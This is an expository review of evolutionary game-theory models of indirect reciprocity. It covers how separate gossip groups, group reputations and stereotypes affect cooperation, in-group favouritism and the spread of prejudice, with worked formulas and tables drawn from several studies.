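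After a single mistake, four people who all followed the norm have a good reputation in their own group and a bad one in the other. Helping also spreads disagreement. If another member of group A helps Anna, group A's observer approves, but group B's observer, who considers Anna bad, disapproves.

Stern judging again passes disagreements on, so the two observers disagree about a donor whenever they disagreed about the recipient, unless one of them makes a fresh mistake. Let D be the share of people about whom they disagree, and e = 2μ(1 − μ) the probability that exactly one of them slips. Once D has settled,

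D = D(1 − e) + (1 − D)e,

which gives D = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. Rarer mistakes only delay the outcome. If μ is 1% and the groups start in full agreement, they disagree about a quarter of the population once everyone has been a donor about 17 times.

An observer approves of an outsider only if the two groups agreed about the last person that outsider met, so about half of all outsiders look good. Inside a group, donors and observers use the same record, so an observer disapproves of a donor only by mistake. Nakamura and Masuda got the same figures from approximate equations.

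Simple standing prevents most of the damage because it always counts helping as good, so observers who disagree about a recipient still approve of a donor who helps. Their disagreement spreads to the donor only when the donor refuses to help, which is rare when nearly everyone has a good reputation. When two groups mix at random, the share of outsiders who look bad is about three times the error rate.

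### How much help survives, and when it is stable

These are the results for two equal groups that mix at random (n = 2, w = 1/2), with an error rate of 1%:

| | Stern judging | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members whom their own group considers good | 99% | 99% |
| Share of members whom the other group considers good | 50% | 97% |
| Share of meetings in which the donor helps | about 75% | 98% |
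| b/c at which the population is stable | above 1.5 | between 1 and 2 |

The bottom row covers two rivals, people who never help and people who always help. It holds when errors are rare.

Under stern judging, the threat to residents comes from unconditional defectors. A resident gives and receives help in three quarters of meetings, and so earns ¾(b − c). A defector looks good to an observer only after refusing to help someone the observer considers bad. Each observer considers almost nobody in their own group bad, but half of the other group, which is a quarter of the population, so the defector earns b/4. Residents therefore do better when b/c is above 1.5. In a single group with so few errors, a ratio barely above 1 would be enough.

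Under simple standing, defectors cannot invade, but people who always help can. Residents sometimes refuse to help a person whom only their own group considers bad, and the other group blames them for it. Someone who always helps avoids this blame but also helps the few people who look bad. With two groups, always helping is the better strategy when b/c is above 2. This seems a mild failure of the norm, since the newcomers help more than the residents do.

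Under either norm, individuals don't gain by adding deliberate prejudice to the accidental kind. In the stern judging population, for example, a member of A who refuses to help any B looks good to three quarters of the As but only a quarter of the Bs, and earns ½(b − c), less than a resident's ¾(b − c). Nakamura and Masuda accordingly find that favouritism can be stable in their model only if it is partial.

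More groups make stern judging harder to sustain. Nakamura and Masuda's general condition against defectors is

b/c > (n − 1)(1 + w) / [1 + (n − 3)w + nw²].

If people mix at random, w is 1/n and the right-hand side reduces to (n + 1)/2, so the ratio must exceed 2 with three groups and 5 with nine. In the limit where each person is a group of one, no finite benefit is enough.

### Camps that form without any groups

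Hostile camps can form without existing groups. Oishi and colleagues examined all sixteen second-order norms, and their stern judges split into two camps after starting with random opinions. In their model, each person keeps a private opinion of everyone else, sees every act and never makes a mistake. Each opinion starts out good with probability p, independently of the others.

Their proof is easier to follow if we imagine that each person has a list of what everyone thinks of them. Under stern judging, a donor who helps takes over the recipient's list, because those who thought well of the recipient now think well of the donor and the rest think badly of the donor. A donor who refuses takes over the same list with every entry reversed. Since donors only copy or reverse existing lists, the original ones disappear one at a time as their owners act as donors, until every list is a copy or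 a reversal of a single original.

From then on, the people who initially thought well of that one person agree about everybody, and those who thought badly of that person hold the opposite opinion about everybody. The population has split into two camps, with shares p and 1 − p, because people initially disagreed about one individual. Each camp approves of its own members and helps only them.

Groups cannot turn against each other in this way under twelve of the sixteen norms, because everybody judges at least one kind of act the same way, which creates agreement. Under simple standing, helping is such an act. Opinions can remain split under the other four norms, but stern judging is the only one under which people form camps that help their own members and refuse to help the rest.

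A population split like this resists defectors only if

b/c > ½[1/(2p − 1)² + 1].

The threshold ratio is about 1.3 when the two camps make up 90% and 10% of the population, and 3.6 when they make up 70% and 30%. When the camps are equal, no ratio is high enough. Defectors do well between equal camps because refusing to help a member of one camp earns them the approval of the other. They therefore receive help half the time, as often as an honest person does, without ever helping anyone.

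In Oishi and colleagues' model, the two camps refuse each other completely, whereas Nakamura and Masuda's groups still help outsiders half the time. The difference comes from errors. Nothing disturbs the pattern in the first model once it has formed, but in the second, new errors keep disrupting the two records, so the records never fully agree or become exact opposites.

Under the judging norm (IIIb), a population can break into more than two camps. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* explains this by comparing the norm with stern judging. A stern judge approves of anyone who refuses to help a bad person, so the enemy of an enemy becomes a friend and only two camps can exist. Under judging, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person stays bad, so three or more camps can all be hostile to one another. When observers make rare mistakes, individuals leave their camp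 to found a new one or join another. In simulations, this produced one large camp and several small ones. People then consider only about 30% of the population good, compared with half when two equal camps judge sternly.

### Strict norms and hard times

Strict norms do not always protect a society from intolerance. When the two groups don't share information, stern judging produces much more in-group bias than simple standing because it condemns people who help those with bad reputations. Nakamura and Masuda tested this by having observers use stern judging some of the time and simple standing otherwise. In-group bias grew and cooperation fell as observers used stern judging more often.

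The norms in Family III, which kept intolerance out altogether, don't all protect against hostility here either. Judging leads to many hostile camps, but under the more lenient staying (IIIa) everyone ends up approving of everyone. A norm that protects against people who reject outsiders on principle may do nothing against honest disagreement, and I see no reason to expect the two kinds of protection to go together.

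Hardship also works differently. In the intolerance model it is high stress that lets hostility in. Nakamura and Masuda added the same kind of failure to their simulations, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, and found less in-group bias as well as less help. For two equal groups that judge sternly, mix at random and rarely misjudge, the gap between the share of members whom their own group considers good and the share whom the other group does works out at

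(1 − ε)/2.

At ε = 0.5, the figures are 71% for insiders and 46% for outsiders. The gap is narrower, but outsiders are no better off, since their figure has fallen from 50%. Insiders have lost more because their failures now count against them within their own group.

Merging the groups' records would remove this bias, and Nakamura and Masuda's equations give ordinary cooperation when everybody shares one observer. Merging would not help in the intolerance model, because everyone there already sees every act.

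### What separate gossip does to cooperation

Nakamura and Masuda asked whether a population in which everyone consults reputations can resist the first few newcomers. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) follows whole populations as people copy more successful strategies. The model divides the population into "gossip groups", each with its own shared view of everyone. People can always help, never help, or help those whom their group considers good. In the main examples, the recipient gains twice what the helper gives up (b/c = 2), and there is a 2% chance of failing to help and a 2% chance of misjudging.

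Under stern judging, cooperation among people who consult reputations falls from 93% with one gossip group to 71% with two. Each of the two groups considers 97% of its own members good and 47% of the other's. Defectors also win from more starting mixtures of strategies, so the population is less likely to end up cooperating. With three or more groups, cooperation falls further and eventually stops being stable. This fits the condition above, since the threshold for three groups that mix at random is exactly 2.

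Simple standing holds up much better. The number of gossip groups has only a weak effect on cooperation, and defectors can't invade regardless of how many groups there are. When there are many groups, some people who always help can enter and form a stable mixture with those who consult reputations.

Kessinger and colleagues also found that stern judging can persist in populations with more groups if people are insular, meaning that they meet outsiders less often than they would by chance. Insular people aren't biased about whom they help, but they spend more time among people who share their view of everyone's reputation, so less of their help goes to someone whose group thinks badly of them. This raises the average reputation in the population and lowers the reputation people need in order to earn more than a defector.

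Stern judging can sustain cooperation among as many as five groups if insularity is strong. Under Nakamura and Masuda's condition, more than about 45% of meetings must be within the group when b/c = 2, compared with 20% under random mixing among five groups.

Insularity also evolves, because a newcomer who is more insular than the residents always does better unless interactions with outsiders bring greater benefits than interactions with insiders. People can therefore end up avoiding the other group without disliking it, because misunderstandings leave them worse off. This avoidance also protects cooperation, so a campaign to make the groups mix could reduce how much people help each other if each group still gossiped only among itself.

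Kessinger and colleagues conclude that societies with many separate moral judges will become either uncooperative or tribal, and suggest that this may help explain why centralised states arose. Their conclusion needs a condition, because their own results for the simple standing norm don't show it. The link to states is speculation, since the model contains no rulers, taxes or wars.

### When people can change groups

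Group membership was fixed in all of these results. Kessinger and colleagues also let people move to the group whose members earn more, and those who move adopt its norm and all its opinions. In this version of the model, everyone helps according to reputation.

If two gossip groups follow the same norm, the larger one usually grows until it has absorbed the smaller, because its members have more people around who share their views. Under stern judging without errors, everyone gets help from all of their own group and half of the other, so a member of a group with share y earns (b − c)(1 + y)/2. With b = 2 and c = 1, that is 0.85 in a 70% group and 0.65 in a 30% group.

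If the groups follow different norms, the smaller one can win. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of their own members whom groups 1 and 2 consider good. Let r₁ be the share of group 1 whom group 2 considers good, and r₂ the share of group 2 whom group 1 considers good. When the groups are the same size, group 1 earns more if

(b − c)(s₁ − s₂) + (b + c)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

Suppose group 1 uses stern judging and group 2 uses simple standing. Both groups consider 96% of their own members good, so the first term is zero. But group 2 considers 83% of the stern judges good, while the stern judges consider only 75% of group 2 good, so the stern judges receive more help from the other group than they give it. At b = 2 and c = 1, they earn about 0.12 more per round, which is enough for them to take over the population if they start at somewhat less than half of it, but not if they start as a handful of people.

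Stern judging has this advantage over each of the other common second-order norms, except shunning when b/c is low. Under shunning, a donor gets a bad reputation for any dealing with a bad person. Kessinger and colleagues discount this exception because defectors could enter as shunners spread. Among the leading eight, only the norm called judging ever beats stern judging, and only when b is small. Insularity further strengthens stern judging's position.

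A norm that lowers cooperation between groups can spread because its followers, unlike others, don't waste help on people who won't return it. This advantage depends on group members sharing more than the norm, though. When Kessinger and colleagues let members share only a norm and judge each person for themselves, stern judging did poorly, and simple standing beat the other second-order norms over a range of benefits from cooperation.

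Nakamura and Masuda compared the earnings of groups with different norms and got a slightly less decisive result. Their populations had eight or twenty groups, with 60% of meetings inside the group. Stern judging groups always earned more at b/c = 2, but at 6 the outcome depended on which norm was already common. At 4, with eight groups, a stable mixture of the two norms was also possible. Stern judging therefore wins most reliably when the benefit of help is low relative to its cost.

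Which of these results apply depends on what divides the groups. People can change their party or circle of friends and, with more difficulty, their religion. Only the results with fixed membership are relevant to groups defined by something people can't change, such as skin colour.

### Getting people to agree

Because disagreement about reputations causes the damage, much recent work looks for ways to reduce it. Stern judging is often the best norm when everyone agrees about reputations, but it is highly inefficient in most models where people judge privately. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) connects the two kinds of model by considering how far people align their opinions. Even the very large search by Peña and colleagues assumes that everyone accepts a single observer's verdict.

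Gossip and public institutions can help people agree about each other's reputations, but both need people to pass information on. Alternatively, each person can look at more of the evidence and judge it more forgivingly. Lab Manager's *A Method of 'Look Twice, Forgive Once' Can Sustain Social Cooperation* describes a mathematical model in which observers check two of a person's acts and overlook one bad one. In the model, this rule sustains cooperation without institutions.

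Another option is to judge the recipient as well as the donor. Murase and Hilbe (2023) studied norms of this kind in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*. Kobe University (2026) reports a study by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, that applies the idea to people who judge privately. In the study's most effective rule, recipient image scoring, onlookers think well of a person who receives help and badly of one who doesn't. Tham and colleagues tested more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which involve some judgement of the recipient.

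The rule works because everyone who watches an act sees the same thing happen to the recipient. Whatever they thought of that person before, they now agree. Adding it to the two-observer model at the start of this section shows how strong the effect could be. If people act as donors and recipients equally often, and observers slip as often about one as about the other, the disagreement under stern judging settles at

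D = 2e/(1 + 2e).

With an error rate of 1%, the observers disagree about 4% of the population instead of half.

A person can now get a bad reputation without doing anything. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying, and adds that experiments need to test whether people really form reputations this way. Economic stress would make the problem worse, because people would look undeserving after meeting a donor too poor to help them.

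Deliberate intolerance would also do more damage if onlookers judged recipients by how others treat them. In the model of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, an intolerant A who refuses a B harms their own reputation among tolerant people but not the B's. With this change, each refusal would also lower the B's reputation among tolerant people, who would then refuse that B themselves.

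## What happens when outsiders are judged by their group's reputation?

Groups can keep helping each other even when people know nothing about an outsider except the reputation of the outsider's group. In the models, this works if people think badly of members of their own group who refuse to help a deserving outsider, and if they still use personal records often enough for each person's own conduct to matter.

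A group reputation is a single reputation that people use for everyone in a group instead of each member's own record. It is attractive because there is less to remember, since someone who deals with two outside groups of a hundred people each has to remember two reputations instead of two hundred. Masuda, who built group reputations into a model of indirect reciprocity, also points to people's habit of seeing outsiders as more alike than they are, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. In Penn Today's *Does stereotyping impact cooperative behavior?*, the biologist Joshua Plotkin gives the example of a bank that knows a loan applicant is a keen weightlifter. The bank lets its opinion of weightlifters influence the decision, so the applicant gains or loses by what other weightlifters have done.

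### Why help a member of another group?

Masuda's population has infinitely many very large groups, and a donor and a recipient come from the same group with probability w. Donors know the personal reputation of everyone in their own group, but only the group reputation of outsiders. An observer from the donor's group judges each act and updates the donor's personal reputation. If the recipient is an outsider, an observer from another group also judges the act, and that judgment becomes the reputation of the donor's group.

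The groups are so large that one person's conduct has no noticeable effect on how outsiders treat that person. Any reason to help an outsider must therefore come from the donor's own group. Suppose everyone helps insiders with a good reputation and members of groups with a good reputation, and mistakes are rare. Everyone then earns b − c. A newcomer who refuses all outsiders gets a bad reputation at home each time, and so has a good one only a share w of the time. Outsiders go on helping the newcomer, whose group still has a good name. The newcomer earns

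b[w² + (1 − w)] − cw,

which is less than a resident's payoff by (1 − w)(bw − c). Refusing outsiders therefore pays only if bw is below c. At b/c = 2, more than half of all meetings must take place within groups to prevent this, and at b/c = 5 more than a fifth.

Masuda then searched all 65,536 arrangements of this kind, each combining one action rule with three norms. There are sixteen action rules, since people can treat insiders and outsiders differently. Each norm is one of the sixteen second-order norms. People use the first to judge how members of their own group treat insiders, the second to judge how those members treat outsiders, and the third to judge how members of other groups treat outsiders. In 588 arrangements, not counting duplicates that only swap the words "good" and "bad", people help each other and no single newcomer with a different action rule can invade. All 588 require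 bw > c.

A similar condition applies when people stereotype insiders as well. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) modelled two equal groups whose members judge a recipient by group reputation in a share p of meetings and by personal record in the rest. To form a group reputation, an observer watches one randomly chosen member and applies that judgement to the whole group. A defector then loses help only from people who consult personal records. If mistakes are rare and looking up records does not reduce payoffs, cooperation is safe from defectors when b(1 − p) > c, which is Masuda's condition with 1 − p in place of w.

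At b/c = 3, cooperation could therefore survive with people using stereotypes in up to two thirds of meetings. Kawakatsu and colleagues assumed that 2% of attempts to help fail and 2% of judgements are wrong, which lowers the limit to about 55% in their equations. At 67%, they found that universal defection was the only stable outcome. If people use only stereotypes, a defector gets as much help as anyone else. Taylor Kessinger, one of the researchers, describes this in Penn Today as free riding on the group's reputation.

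### Double standards

A group that changes its behaviour can also change its reputation, so Masuda tested whether the 588 combinations could resist invasion by groups as well as by individuals. In one test, a group with the same norms adopts a different action rule. In the other, a group arrives from a different stable population and brings its own norms. The table lists the surviving combinations in which people always help fellow members, with their payoffs when mistakes are rare.

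| Outcome | Help given to outsiders | Payoff | Payoff at b = 2, c = 1, w = 0.6 | Survivors, same norms | Survivors, other norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | always | b − c | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| Partial favouritism | half the time | (b − c)(1 + w)/2 | 0.8 | 12 | 4 |
| Perfect favouritism | never | (b − c)w | 0.6 | 240 | 128 |

Many combinations have perfect favouritism, but that doesn't mean it is the most likely outcome. Masuda checked which populations would last and did not model how they arise.

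Partial favouritism can arise without prejudice. Everyone is willing to help members of any group with a good reputation, but people judge other groups by image scoring or shunning. Under both rules, refusing to help a member of a group with a bad reputation counts as bad. A group therefore takes on the reputation of the group it last dealt with, and occasional mistakes leave half of all groups with a bad reputation.

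Perfect favouritism depends on a double standard within the group. Members judge it bad to refuse help to an insider with a good reputation, but acceptable to refuse help to an outsider whose group has a good reputation. In some of the stable combinations, they approve of anything a member does to an outsider, and this is enough to stop people from helping outsiders. The intolerant people of the two-group model condemn those who help outsiders, but perfect favouritism doesn't require that.

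If people must use the same norm for all three kinds of judgement, favouritism disappears. Among populations whose members always help others in their own group, only full cooperation survives, under simple standing or stern judging. The rule that protects good insiders then also protects outsiders whose group has a good reputation, because a donor who refuses to help one looks bad to both groups. Favouritism can survive if people use the same norm for only two of the three kinds. Partial favouritism can survive if they judge their own group's members by one norm whoever the recipient is, and perfect favouritism can survive if they judge all dealings with outsiders by one norm.

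A single norm doesn't guarantee much help. When w is below one half, a population that uses shunning throughout can survive the test against groups with the same norms, even if its members help in only half of their meetings with insiders and outsiders alike.

Masuda also found that no set of norms supports both full cooperation and favouritism. Urging people to treat outsiders better would therefore fail unless people also changed how they judged each other.

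Judging acts within and between groups by different norms can be harmless if both norms protect people who deserve help. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied such separate norms in a population with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, where everyone knew each person's reputation. They set b/c at 5 and both kinds of error at 1%. All the combinations of norms that gave the most cooperation and nearly equal payoffs used stern judging or simple standing for each kind of act, but not necessarily the same one for both.

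Smit and Santos also found that if the majority never helps anyone, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, whereas the majority can still cooperate when the minority never helps. Masuda's condition explains the difference. Only one in ten of a minority member's meetings is with another minority member, so a good reputation that only the minority rewards is worth 0.1b, half the cost of helping. For a majority member, a good reputation that only the majority rewards is worth 0.9b, or 4.5 times the cost.

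The second half of the study replaced evolution with computer agents that learned by trial and error. Some norms that supported fair cooperation in theory often failed to produce it, even at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 10. Stern judging and its close variants still produced it reliably at that ratio, but at lower ratios the outcome depended heavily on how many agents started out cooperative.

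### Do group reputations make people help more or less?

A stereotype is less accurate than a personal record, but more people may agree on it. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that agreement matters more than accuracy, and that people help most when they all use whichever information the population shares more widely. The table, calculated from their equations, gives the share of meetings in which donors help under stern judging.

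| Personal records | Group reputations | Nobody stereotypes | People stereotype half the time | Everybody stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone agrees | everyone agrees | 94% | 82% | 94% |
| each person has their own opinion | everyone agrees | 49% | 60% | 94% |
| everyone agrees | each person has their own opinion | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| each person has their own opinion | each person has their own opinion | 49% | 49% | 49% |

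In the first row, individual and group reputations work equally well when used alone but badly when used together. A donor who refuses to help a woman because her group has a bad reputation looks unjust to an observer who knows that her own record is good. Under stern judging, the disagreement then spreads to other people.

Stereotypes do best in the second row, where they nearly double the amount of help. But the 94% figure is for a population with no unconditional defectors, and one who enters it can bring cooperation down.

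If people agree with their own group's opinions but not with the other group's, they favour insiders, as they do when groups keep separate records of individuals.

### When do stereotypes turn negative?

People can also form stereotypes from their own dealings with a group, without any gossip. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, modelled people who play the donation game repeatedly, so this is a theory of repayment and not of indirect reciprocity. Each person remembers a circle of acquaintances individually and sorts everyone else into groups. They help a member of a group with probability

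r + sh,

where h is the share of that group's members who helped them in the previous round. The number r is their willingness to help a group that gave them nothing, and s is how strongly they respond to being helped.

Only two kinds of strategy can resist invasion. People with r + s = 1 always help a group whose members all helped them, and people with r = 0 never help a group that gave them nothing. While everyone is helping, all strategies with r + s = 1 lead to the same behaviour, so they replace one another by chance. The population may eventually drift to one that is too forgiving to keep out people who refuse to help. Over time, the population therefore alternates between periods of help and periods of refusal. Stewart and Raihani call a stereotype warm, or positive, if people on average help members of the group more often than not.

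Stereotypes are more likely to be negative when people deal with many members of the same group. A member who refuses to help makes outsiders a little less willing to help everyone in the group, so that member bears only a fraction of the consequences. In simulations with ten groups, stereotypes stayed positive up to about 50 members per group when the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping (b/c) was 20, but only up to about 10 when it was 5. These figures count only the members a person deals with.

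People are pessimistic about a group if they are less willing to help its members than those members have been to help them. In the extreme case, they stop helping the whole group after one member refuses. By Stewart and Raihani's approximate formula, average attitudes become pessimistic while people still help the group in at least two thirds of meetings. Two groups can therefore look friendly even though many of their members would stop helping after one refusal.

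People stereotype more when remembering individuals takes more mental effort. In the model, each extra bit of information that people remember reduces their payoff by a fixed fraction. At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, people remember everyone individually if that fraction is below about one in ten thousand. As it rises, circles of acquaintances shrink and people sort outsiders into fewer, larger groups. Above about one half, nobody remembers individuals. Stereotypes remain positive unless the fraction is very high. People also stereotype more when help is more valuable, because cooperation can then survive with larger groups and people don't need to remember as much.

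A sudden crisis can turn these stereotypes negative. Stewart and Raihani let a population settle at b/c = 5, then cut the ratio to 2.5 before people had time to change their circles or redraw their groups. When mental costs were moderate, positive stereotypes became negative, because the groups had grown to a size that worked only while help was valuable. Stewart and Raihani conclude that helping people change how they divide others into groups may matter more than stopping them from stereotyping.

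Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also expect a low benefit-to-cost ratio to turn groups against each other, but in their model, two intolerant groups stay intolerant even if the ratio rises. In Stewart and Raihani's equations, average warmth depends on the current benefit-to-cost ratio and the size of the groups, so it should recover if the ratio does. Recovery could take a long time, because the average is taken over many switches between helping and refusing.

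### Why is stereotyping hard to give up?

Kawakatsu and colleagues also let people change how much they stereotype. They assumed that looking up a personal record lowers a donor's payoff by η each time, while using a stereotype does not. Stereotyping spreads more easily when η is high, when help is worth little, and when mistakes are common. Mistakes favour stereotypes because one judgement covers a whole group, which gives observers fewer chances to go wrong. If everybody keeps private opinions about both individuals and groups, any η above zero leads to complete stereotyping. They suggest that this may be why stereotyping is so widespread, since early societies had no institutions to broadcast reputations.

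Once stereotyping is common, it can outlast the conditions that favoured it. Suppose that help is worth b = 3 to the recipient and costs the helper c = 1, and that everyone agrees on the reputations of individuals and groups. In the model, stereotypers can't enter a population that uses personal records until looking one up costs about 0.93, almost as much as helping. But once stereotyping is established, it lasts until that cost falls to about 0.35. At that point people still use stereotypes in about 85% of meetings, and a slightly lower cost makes them stop altogether. Helping then rises from about 87% of meetings to 94%.

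Personal records and group reputations are each useful only while other people act on them. In a population that uses personal records, a stereotyper refuses many people whom others consider good, and so gets a bad record and less help. When most people stereotype, few donors consult personal records, so having a good one brings little help. The records also become less informative, because observers who judge by them see donors making choices for other reasons. In the model, only half of the population has a good personal record if everyone stereotypes.

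When looking up records takes as much effort as helping, stereotyping also lets in-group favouritism spread. Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled a population of stereotypers, people who consult records, and people who always help their own group and never help outsiders. Stereotypers replaced the people who consulted records, and then those who helped only insiders replaced the stereotypers. A population can therefore become divided because people wanted to save effort, even if no one was hostile to the other group at first.

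### Impressions of a strategy

In these models, people fall into groups whether or not they behave alike. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, by Ming Wei and colleagues, instead applies stereotypes to strategies, or ways of behaving, without group labels. If nearly everyone follows one strategy, its standing is the share of its followers who have a good reputation. A rare newcomer with another strategy ignores the recipient's record with some probability, called the strength of stereotyping. When this happens, the newcomer treats the recipient as good with a probability equal to the strategy's standing. For example, if 95% of residents are good, a stereotyping newcomer treats any resident as good 95% of the time.

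Stereotyping makes more kinds of cooperation stable. With b/c = 1.5 and both kinds of error at 2%, 25 combinations of norm and action rule are cooperative and stable without stereotyping, 44 when its strength is 0.2, and 60 when newcomers always stereotype. Eight of the added combinations earn at least 90% of the greatest possible payoff, as the leading eight do. They use the same norms as the leading eight, and their action rules differ only when a bad donor meets a bad recipient, prescribing refusal where the leading eight prescribe help and help where the leading eight prescribe refusal.

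Each becomes stable above a threshold of stereotyping, which is roughly proportional to the total error rate. At the same error rates and b/c, Wei and colleagues' formulas put it between about 0.7% for consistent standing and 7% for IIb. Under stern judging, the threshold is approximately

(μ + ε)(b + c)/(2b),

where μ is again the rate of mistaken judgements. With μ and ε both at 2%, this gives 3.3%.

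The thresholds are low because the leading eight's advantage is small. Under stern judging, for example, the new rule makes bad donors help bad recipients, which lowers their payoff by c and leaves their reputation bad. A newcomer who refuses avoids that loss but gains little, because two people with bad reputations rarely meet. A newcomer who stereotypes sometimes loses a good reputation by refusing a good person or helping a bad one, so even a little stereotyping harms the newcomer more than the better rule helps.

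Wei and colleagues conclude that rough impressions need not undermine cooperation if they reflect behaviour. The model gives this only limited support, because residents always consult personal records and only newcomers stereotype. The additional strategies are stable because their rivals are at a disadvantage. Stereotyping also does not keep out defectors, who never help regardless of what they believe about the recipient. Wei and colleagues add that stereotypes can be harmful when they are detached from behaviour or assign people to categories they cannot control. This warning probably applies to groups defined by religion or skin colour.

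### Can a group lose its bad name?

In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model, intolerant people judge every outsider bad, whatever the outsider does. In Masuda's model, a group with a bad reputation can recover quickly if people judge other groups by stern judging or simple standing. It regains a good reputation as soon as an observer from another group sees one of its members help someone from a good group or refuse to help someone from a bad one.

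Masuda left out failed attempts to help, but his equation for group reputations can include them. If 10% of attempts fail and observers misjudge 1% of acts, about 90% of groups have a good reputation under stern judging or simple standing. Only about 8% do under image scoring or shunning, because a group that refuses to help a bad group gets a bad reputation too. Help between groups would almost disappear under those two norms, even if no one became intolerant. If the failures then stopped, help would slowly return as occasional mistakes in a group's favour spread in the same way, until half of all groups had a good reputation again.

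Judging people by their group's reputation is unfair to individuals, even when the group can earn a good one. One member's refusal to help gives every member a bad name, including those who have always helped. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, a person has no more reason to behave well towards people who judge them only by their group than towards people who are intolerant of outsiders, since good behavior would not change how either treats them. Unlike outsiders facing intolerance, however, the group's members can improve their reputation together.

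People may refuse to help any outsiders even when every group has a good reputation. This happens in 72 of the 240 combinations that lead to perfect favouritism in Masuda's first test against groups, because people's own group doesn't blame them for refusing.

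## What happens when prejudice itself can spread, fade or be learned?

In models where people can pick up prejudice from one another, populations often become quite prejudiced, even if they start with no prejudice. It fades if people deal mostly with outsiders or, in one model, if they are less eager to copy whoever is richest. These models follow a whole population over many generations, whereas Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta show only whether the first few intolerant newcomers become more common.

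### Prejudice as a trait people copy

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018, *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*) simulated 100 people in several subpopulations, each with its own unchangeable trait. Each person also has a level of prejudice (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1). People who share both the trait and the level form a group, so five subpopulations allow 25 groups. People change groups by changing their level of prejudice, whereas in the model of Kessinger and colleagues they move to a group that earns more and then adopt its opinions.

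Everyone has two reputations, one within their own group and one universal, and both run from −5 to +5. A donor compares their own in-group reputation with the recipient's. If the recipient is an outsider, the donor instead uses the recipient's universal reputation, multiplied by 1 minus the donor's prejudice. The rule that usually evolves is to help anyone who ranks equal or higher and refuse anyone who ranks lower. Suppose a donor with a reputation of 2 meets an outsider with a reputation of 4. At a prejudice of 0.25 the outsider counts as a 3 and gets help, but at 0.75 the outsider counts as a 1 and gets none.

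This prejudice is milder than intolerance in the two-group model. A group excuses members who refuse an outsider of apparently lower rank but doesn't praise them for it, and helping an outsider improves a member's reputation. Because of the multiplication, a fully prejudiced donor counts every outsider as exactly 0. Outsiders with a bad record therefore gain from the prejudice, and a fully prejudiced donor whose own in-group reputation is 0 or less still helps every outsider.

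Each generation plays 5,000 donation games, so each person is the donor about 50 times. The benefit of help is only 1.43 times its cost. After the games, about one person in ten copies someone's strategy, including their prejudice, and high earners are copied most. Each part of a copied strategy has a 1% chance of changing at random, so a random change alters someone's prejudice about once every ten generations. Most simulations ran for 50,000 generations, and the results are averages over ten runs.

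In the first experiment, nobody was prejudiced at the start, and people could also change how often they dealt with their own group and how often they copied from it. Within 10,000 generations, prejudice was established and people mostly dealt with and copied from their own group. Help also spread, but mainly inside the groups. Prejudiced people avoid the sacrifice of helping outsiders and still earn a good reputation in their own group. Unprejudiced people keep helping outsiders who don't help them back, and their groups eventually tend to turn to unconditional defection, helping neither insiders nor outsiders.

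### What raises and lowers prejudice

Whitaker and colleagues measured the average level of prejudice, not how often prejudice "wins". In further simulations they fixed the share of meetings and the share of copying that take place within the group. Three quite different societies reached the same cooperation level of 0.7:

| Meetings within the group | Copying within the group | Average prejudice |
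|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

If prejudice had no effect on earnings and random changes picked all five levels equally often, average prejudice would be about 0.5. Selection therefore clearly favours prejudice only in the last row, and the middle row is below this chance level. The spread of prejudice levels supports this reading. When 30% or 50% of copying and at least 20% of meetings were inside the group, the standard deviation was 0.3 to 0.4, close to the 0.35 that five equally likely levels would give. Whitaker and colleagues also attribute this spread to random drift.

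Contact with outsiders reduces prejudice most dependably. People who deal mainly with outsiders depend on them for help, and outsiders judge them by their universal reputation, which suffers when a prejudiced person refuses someone of equal or higher standing. Whitaker and colleagues also found that copying from the whole population lowers average prejudice at every level of contact. They expect less prejudice when help costs less relative to its benefit, because refusing outsiders then saves less. Similarly, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that intolerant newcomers do better when the benefit-to-cost ratio is low.

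The two models also agree about unequal groups, though for different reasons. Whitaker and colleagues compared two subpopulations of 50 with two of 90 and 10, keeping half of all meetings and half of all copying inside the group. Prejudice rose much higher in both subpopulations when the split was unequal. In the two-group model, minorities are vulnerable because their members meet mostly outsiders. That cannot be the reason in Whitaker and colleagues' model, where everyone meets outsiders equally often as a donor.

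Whitaker and colleagues' own explanation is that members of a small group are more likely to copy a successful prejudiced member, and that copying across the population then spreads the attitude to the majority. The first step is puzzling because, under their definitions, everyone in a group has the same level of prejudice. Copying a fellow member therefore cannot change it, and prejudice can pass between people only when someone copies from the whole population.

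The way donors find recipients may matter more. At the start, the 90 majority members have half of their meetings as donors with the 10 minority members. For each turn that everyone takes as donor, a minority member is therefore a recipient about five times and a majority member only about 0.56 times. With nine times as many chances to receive help, minority members are the richest people in the population, so others copy them. An attitude that happens to become common among them would then spread to everybody. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the result depends on an arbitrary feature of the simulation.

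### Can a prejudiced population recover?

Whitaker and colleagues started with everyone fully prejudiced and half of all copying happening within the group, then varied the number of subpopulations. Average prejudice fell as the number of subpopulations grew, but only when 90% of meetings were with outsiders.

Random change occasionally produces a few unprejudiced people. If there is only one subpopulation, they all belong to the same group, so 90% of their meetings are with prejudiced people who rarely help them. With several subpopulations, unprejudiced people appear in different ones, so they count as outsiders to each other, meet more often and help each other.

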